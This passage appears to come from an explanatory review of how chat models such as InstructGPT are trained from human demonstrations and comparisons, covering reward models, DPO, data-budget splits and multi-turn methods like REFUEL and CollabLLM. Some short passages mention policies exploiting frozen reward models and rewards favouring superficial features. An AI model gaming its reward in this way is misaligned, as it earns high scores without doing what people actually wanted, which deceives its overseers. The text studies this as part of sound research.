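The automatic check also works only because researchers wrote the tasks and know the correct outcome. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that later audits found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and rewards, and *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for real ones. A company training an agent on real calls faces Su and colleagues' original problem, because it doesn't know in advance what each caller wants.

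## Chat models trained on demonstrations and then on comparisons

A general chat model may have to explain a poem, plan a holiday or give advice about a quarrel. Most such requests have no equivalent of the database check that can show whether a booking agent succeeded, so developers rely on human judgement, usually in two stages. People first write good answers for the model to copy, then compare answers the model produced.

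Training starts from a language model that has learned from a huge collection of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). This model continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In the terms used for robots, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the complete reply.

### InstructGPT

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made from OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. Most of the prompts, or requests, came from customers. Training had three steps:

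1. Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, is behaviour cloning.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to score answers from these rankings, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. The fine-tuned model answered prompts from a third set of 31,000, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model. This step needed no further human labels.

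Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, with each answer appearing in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together. They also shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0, which is harmless because the comparisons depend only on differences between scores.

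Most of the comparisons came from models that had only been through the first step, so a policy in the third step could drift towards answers unlike any that people had judged. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari policies exploited frozen reward models in this way. Ouyang and colleagues discouraged such drift with a penalty:

training reward = r(prompt, answer) − β log(π(answer | prompt) / π_SFT(answer | prompt))

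Here π_SFT is the model after supervised fine-tuning. If training makes an answer eight times as probable as under π_SFT, the logarithm is about 2.1 and the answer loses about 2.1β points. Training for the final version also continued to include ordinary text prediction, because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

Contractors then compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Among the 175-billion-parameter models, they preferred InstructGPT to the demonstration-only model 73.4% of the time and to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. Contractors who had contributed no training data had similar preferences.

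Adding comparisons to demonstrations clearly helped, but InstructGPT also had far more human data than the demonstration-only model. The researchers did not test a model trained on the extra answers contractors could have written in the time they spent ranking. The test also measured contractors' preferences, which the reward model had learned to predict. The demonstration-only model had itself benefited a little from the rankings, because the researchers used the reward model to choose which version to keep.

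### Where ranking beats imitation

A few months earlier, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had compared the two kinds of training on the same tasks, using models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Each training example paired a better answer with a worse one. Imitation used only the better answer, while preference modelling used both to learn a score.

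The researchers then tested how well each model could recognise good answers, but not how well it could write them. The imitation model picked the answer it gave the higher average log-probability per token, and the preference model picked the one it gave the higher score.

| Task | Type of judgement | Advantage of preference modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two summaries | Ranked | Large |
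| Choosing the most sensible continuation of an event | Ranked | Large |
| Choosing the more pleasant of two situations | Ranked | Large |
| Finding code that passes its tests | Right or wrong | Little or none |
| Completing a passage with the correct word | Right or wrong | Little or none |
| Four kinds of moral judgement, such as whether an action is acceptable | Right or wrong | Little or none |

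On the ranked tasks, the advantage generally grew with model size. Askell and colleagues explain that when quality is a matter of degree, an imitator must either discard all but the best examples or copy many mediocre ones. Sugiyama and colleagues had described the same dilemma for listening dialogues. The dilemma doesn't arise when every answer is either right or wrong, because the imitator can copy all the right ones.

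This rule may not hold for every right-or-wrong task. The researchers note that similar experiments on maths problems had given different results with thousands of times less training data. Their imitation models had already been trained on a great deal of Python code before the test, which may have left little for comparisons to add. In the code test, having more attempts to choose from sometimes lowered the chance that the preference model's top-scoring one was correct, presumably because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong attempt that the model overrates.

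People also make useful comparisons for other purposes, such as when they vote on answers at Stack Exchange or undo vandalism on Wikipedia. When only 500 purpose-made pairs were available, preference models with more than about a billion parameters were more accurate if they were first trained on this kind of data.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A fairer test than InstructGPT's gives every model the same amount of human data and varies the mix of demonstrations and comparisons. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) did this in *Balancing the Budget*, with over 1,000 training runs and budgets of up to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the examples, and comparisons made up the rest. The four tasks were summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school maths problems.

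Each model learned first from the demonstrations, then from the comparisons through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO's loss has the same form as the one GRAPE used for robot arms.

Demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, but for larger datasets the best mixtures contained more comparisons. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations worked about as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations.

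Removing demonstrations hurt results, especially in maths. The untrained model often gave answers without working. DPO penalises departures from the starting model, so it discourages the step-by-step answers that the task needs. The researchers read 50 replies and found that training on 10,000 comparisons had encouraged some reasoning but had not taught the required format. Spending under 10% of the budget on demonstrations first largely solved the problem and improved maths results by 15% to 20%. Demonstrations had a similar role in Montezuma's Revenge.

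In these budgets, a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues generated maths data with the language model GPT-4o, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. They varied the cost ratio from 10:1 to 1:5 and found that, after some initial demonstrations, comparisons were better value at most ratios. In maths, though, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

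Each comparison in these data sets also includes two complete replies, so it provides more information than a one-bit answer. DPO raises the probability of the better reply relative to the other. The models may therefore have learned from comparisons partly what a good reply looks like, which a demonstration would also have shown.

### How much the exact split matters

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, looked for all the splits that work nearly as well as the best one. For a tolerance ε, a split counts as near-optimal if

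performance of the split ≥ (1 − ε) × performance of the best split

If the best split gets 80% of maths problems right, a 5% tolerance counts every split that gets at least 76% as near-optimal. The study used the same four types of task, models with up to 14 billion parameters and budgets of up to 15,000 examples. With a 10% tolerance, the near-optimal splits covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks.

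This seems to conflict with the finding that a good split can be worth four times as much data. Both can be true because performance rises slowly as data accumulates. If quadrupling the data raises accuracy from 76% to 80%, a poor split that scores 76% is within 5% of the best, even though a good split could reach the same score with a quarter of the data. The measure also affects the result. For summaries, Wang and colleagues counted word overlap with a reference summary, which may differ little between a good summary and a mediocre one, while Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better summary.

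Good splits for small models usually suited larger ones from the same family, so developers can test splits with less compute. They can train the smallest model on five splits, find the near-optimal range and use its midpoint for the large model. In the researchers' runs, this choice came within 5% of the large model's best result in 94.3% of cases. The range also tended to be wider for larger models, but Wang and colleagues caution that this may be partly an effect of arithmetic. A 5% tolerance allows a drop of 4 points from a score of 80 but only 2 points from 40.

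The pattern was similar when the second stage used reinforcement learning with a reward instead of DPO, although the results fluctuated more. In both studies, the training data closely matched the test. A general chat model must handle requests its developers did not foresee, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to that case.

### When a separate reward model should help

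DPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, but many of the most capable chat models have used both. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why using both should work better than DPO. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons that trained it, and generating new replies adds no new human judgements.

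They first proved that the two routes produce the same policy under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards. Suppose the reward r for a reply is the log-probability that some policy π gives it. As in the derivation of CPL, reinforcement learning with a bonus for unpredictability then produces a Boltzmann policy, which makes each reply's probability proportional to exp(r). Since r = log π, exp(r) is π(reply), so the resulting policy is π itself.

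In practice, training a separate reward model did make a difference. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts by two routes, using the same human comparisons, starting model and training algorithm. The direct route applied DPO to the human comparisons. The longer route trained a reward model on them, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Summaries from the longer route consistently won more often when GPT-4o was the judge. The longer route could also improve a policy already trained by the direct route, without any new human data.

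Their explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. A neural network can learn a simple rule from fewer examples, so the reward model becomes accurate before a directly fitted policy does. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all possible policies. A classical argument for inferring a reward from demonstrations instead of copying them has the same form.

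The explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging. The longer route then raised the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.
- They scored summaries by word overlap with a human-written reference. A perfect judge would need to know the reference for every post, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. The longer route gave no improvement.

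Nearly tripling the number of posts for which the policy wrote new summaries barely helped, so the benefit did not come simply from having more examples. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as one the same size as the policy, which supports the claim that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

Both predictions held, but the results could have other explanations. Two-word summaries give the policy few alternatives to explore, and a reward model that cannot predict the reference may train the policy poorly. A further prediction, that the advantage vanishes with unlimited data, remains untested. The advantage stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points however much of the data the researchers used.

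The robot experiments are only a partial test. CPL, which also fits a policy directly, beat a reward-model method on most of Hejna and colleagues' robot-arm tasks. But the reward-model method learned from fixed recordings and never scored new attempts, so it lacked the step that improved the summaries. Tien and colleagues' feeding-robot experiment gives reason for caution about the argument itself, because a simple reward can fit nearly all the comparisons and still be wrong.

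### Rewards inferred from written answers

Written answers can also train a reward model, as demonstrations do in classical IRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives reasons to avoid comparisons: they can be noisy, ambiguous and expensive, and sharing data with annotators can raise privacy concerns.

Language is a convenient setting for inverse reinforcement learning because the effect of each action is known exactly. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) point out in *Inverse-RLignment* that choosing a token just adds it to the text. A program can therefore generate as many complete replies as it needs and compare them with the human ones, without the wear and repeated resets involved in running a robot.

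*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) describes a method with two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the best policy for the current reward, and the outer one is to adjust the reward so that this policy is as likely as possible to produce the human-written answers. This is the same idea as maximum-entropy IRL, with a language model as the policy. *From Demonstrations to Rewards: Alignment Without Explicit Human Preferences* (2025) similarly alternates between improving the reward and improving the policy. It reports better results than supervised fine-tuning on the same written answers.

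A simpler approach, called SPIN, treats each human answer as preferred to the policy's own answer to the same prompt. These automatic comparisons do not necessarily add anything to supervised fine-tuning. Swamy and colleagues proved that one version of SPIN has the same average training update. Training in this version pushes down the probability of each answer the policy produces, in proportion to how often the policy produces it. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, these pushes cancel out on average. Any gain must therefore come from another part of the method, such as a separate reward model that can learn a simpler rule.

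If a method beats supervised fine-tuning, that shows copying leaves some of the information in demonstrations unused, but not that demonstrations can replace comparisons. Askell and colleagues' results suggest one reason for doubt, since a set of good answers doesn't show which of two mediocre answers is better. A reward that distinguishes human answers from a model's could also favour superficial features of human writing, just as the feeding robot's reward favoured moving the spoon back.

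### Why single replies are the wrong unit

Each InstructGPT training episode ended after the model received a reward for one reply. This favours answering immediately, even when a question would be more useful. Suppose someone asks for a toast for their sister without naming the occasion. The model could assume a wedding and write a complete toast, or it could ask what the occasion is. A person who sees only the first reply may well prefer the toast.

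Considering the whole conversation can reverse that judgement. Suppose a suitable toast is worth 10 points and an extra exchange subtracts 1. If the assumption is right 60% of the time and the user otherwise gives up, guessing earns 6 points on average. If asking leads to a suitable toast 95% of the time, it earns 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that raters can hardly judge a clarifying question without seeing how the user responds and what the model does next.

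PIRL also learned from judgements of whole dialogues, but it scored conversations that had already taken place. A chat model's conversations change as it is trained. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, explain that the usual shortcut ignores this change. Developers take a recorded conversation and train only the last reply, treating everything before it as fixed. The model therefore learns to continue conversations that an older model began, and may do badly in those it begins itself.

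### Comparing complete conversations

Shani and colleagues instead had the current policy hold two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model predicted which was better. They tested this in a simulated lesson, with one language model playing a teacher and another playing a student who might prefer discussion, lectures or practical work. The teacher had to discover this preference during the lesson. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the comparisons, using written criteria for good teaching.

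One whole-conversation method fit an ordinary reward to the comparisons. Another, MTPO, dropped the reward because a single score per conversation cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. MTPO repeatedly improves the policy against itself, aiming for one that no other policy would beat more than half the time. The table shows how often each method beat a teacher trained only on demonstrations, as judged by Gemini Ultra. The MTPO figures are for a variant that also mixes in the starting policy.

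| Training after the demonstrations | 770-million-parameter teacher | 3-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of single replies | 79.4% | 70.5% |
| Comparisons of whole conversations, with a reward | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| Comparisons of whole conversations, with MTPO | 91.4% | 95.9% |

The model judging single replies was instructed to consider their effect on the rest of the conversation, so a badly worded question does not fully explain the problem. The researchers also continued the conversation from each of two replies and compared the endings. A teacher trained on these comparisons did no better than one trained on judgements of the replies alone. The researchers suggest that estimates based on the endings become outdated because they depend on how the old policy would have continued the conversation.

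They also tested MTPO on a car dealer whose only goal was a high price. Training on comparisons based on the sale price led to an average reward of 57.1, against 58.4 for training on the price itself, so using the weaker signal reduced the reward only slightly.

No people judged the lessons. The teachers learned from Gemini Ultra's preferences, and Gemini Ultra then graded them, so the results show how well each method fits a known judge. They don't show whether real students would prefer the same teachers.

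### Giving one reply credit for what follows

A verdict on a whole conversation does not reveal which reply deserves the credit. Gao and colleagues address this with a method called REFUEL:

1. The policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two different replies, y and y′.
3. The conversation continues separately from each reply to the end.
4. A reward model scores both complete conversations, giving r and r′.

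Because the two conversations share everything before the chosen turn, the difference r − r′ is an unbiased estimate of how much more the first reply is worth. A single estimate can be far off, since the simulated user may happen to respond differently, but the errors average out over many conversations. Training then minimises

[(1/η) × (log(π(y) / π_old(y)) − log(π(y′) / π_old(y′))) − (r − r′)]²

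where η sets the size of the update. If the two conversations score 7 and 5 and η is 0.5, the target for the difference in logarithms is 1. The first reply should then become about 2.7 times as likely, relative to the second, as it was before. As in CPL, the policy's own probabilities take the place of a separate value estimate.

Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user and GPT-4 judged the results, so the comparison again involved no human users. REFUEL outperformed DPO applied to single replies, particularly in later turns. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL also outperformed Llama-3.1-70B in long conversations.

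The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) lists several methods that extend DPO from single replies to whole trajectories. One of them, DMPO, is for agents that need several turns to complete a task.

### CollabLLM and a test with people

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, also value a reply by simulating what might follow. Their program continues the conversation for a few turns with GPT-4o mini playing the user, then calculates

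conversation reward = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + engagement score

The second term penalises conversations that take long to read and write. Another language model supplies the engagement score. A reply's value is the average reward over several simulated continuations. In an ablation on document editing, rewarding replies this way led to better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction than rewarding only the immediate reply.

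The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate the highest-scoring replies, while DPO trained it on pairs of high- and low-scoring ones. Online DPO continued the training on new conversations. The table shows results with a simulated user. The document score measures word overlap with a target article, and the last column is a language model's rating of how interactive the document conversations were.

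| Training | Document score | Code that passes its tests | Correct maths answers | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| None, but with instructions to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| Copying the best replies | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 68 |
| DPO on recorded conversations | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 82 |
| DPO with new conversations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

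The third and fourth rows are close to a direct comparison of demonstrations and preferences, because the same scores determined which replies to copy and which to prefer. DPO did better on all three tasks, which suggests that the rejected replies were informative. Further training on new conversations helped a little more. This fits Swamy and colleagues' expectation that new attempts matter in long interactions, although CollabLLM scores them by simulation and has no learned reward model.

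Task success was only 1.8 to 4 points higher than when the model was simply instructed to ask questions. The much larger gain in interactivity is less surprising because the training reward included a similar rating.

The strongest evidence comes from a study in which 201 crowd workers wrote documents with an anonymous assistant, either CollabLLM or a model without this training. CollabLLM raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. Participants said the other models passively agreed with them, while CollabLLM asked useful questions and made suggestions. CollabLLM's training used no human comparisons. The researchers decided in advance that success, brevity and engagement mattered, and the results suggest this was a reasonable guess for writing documents.
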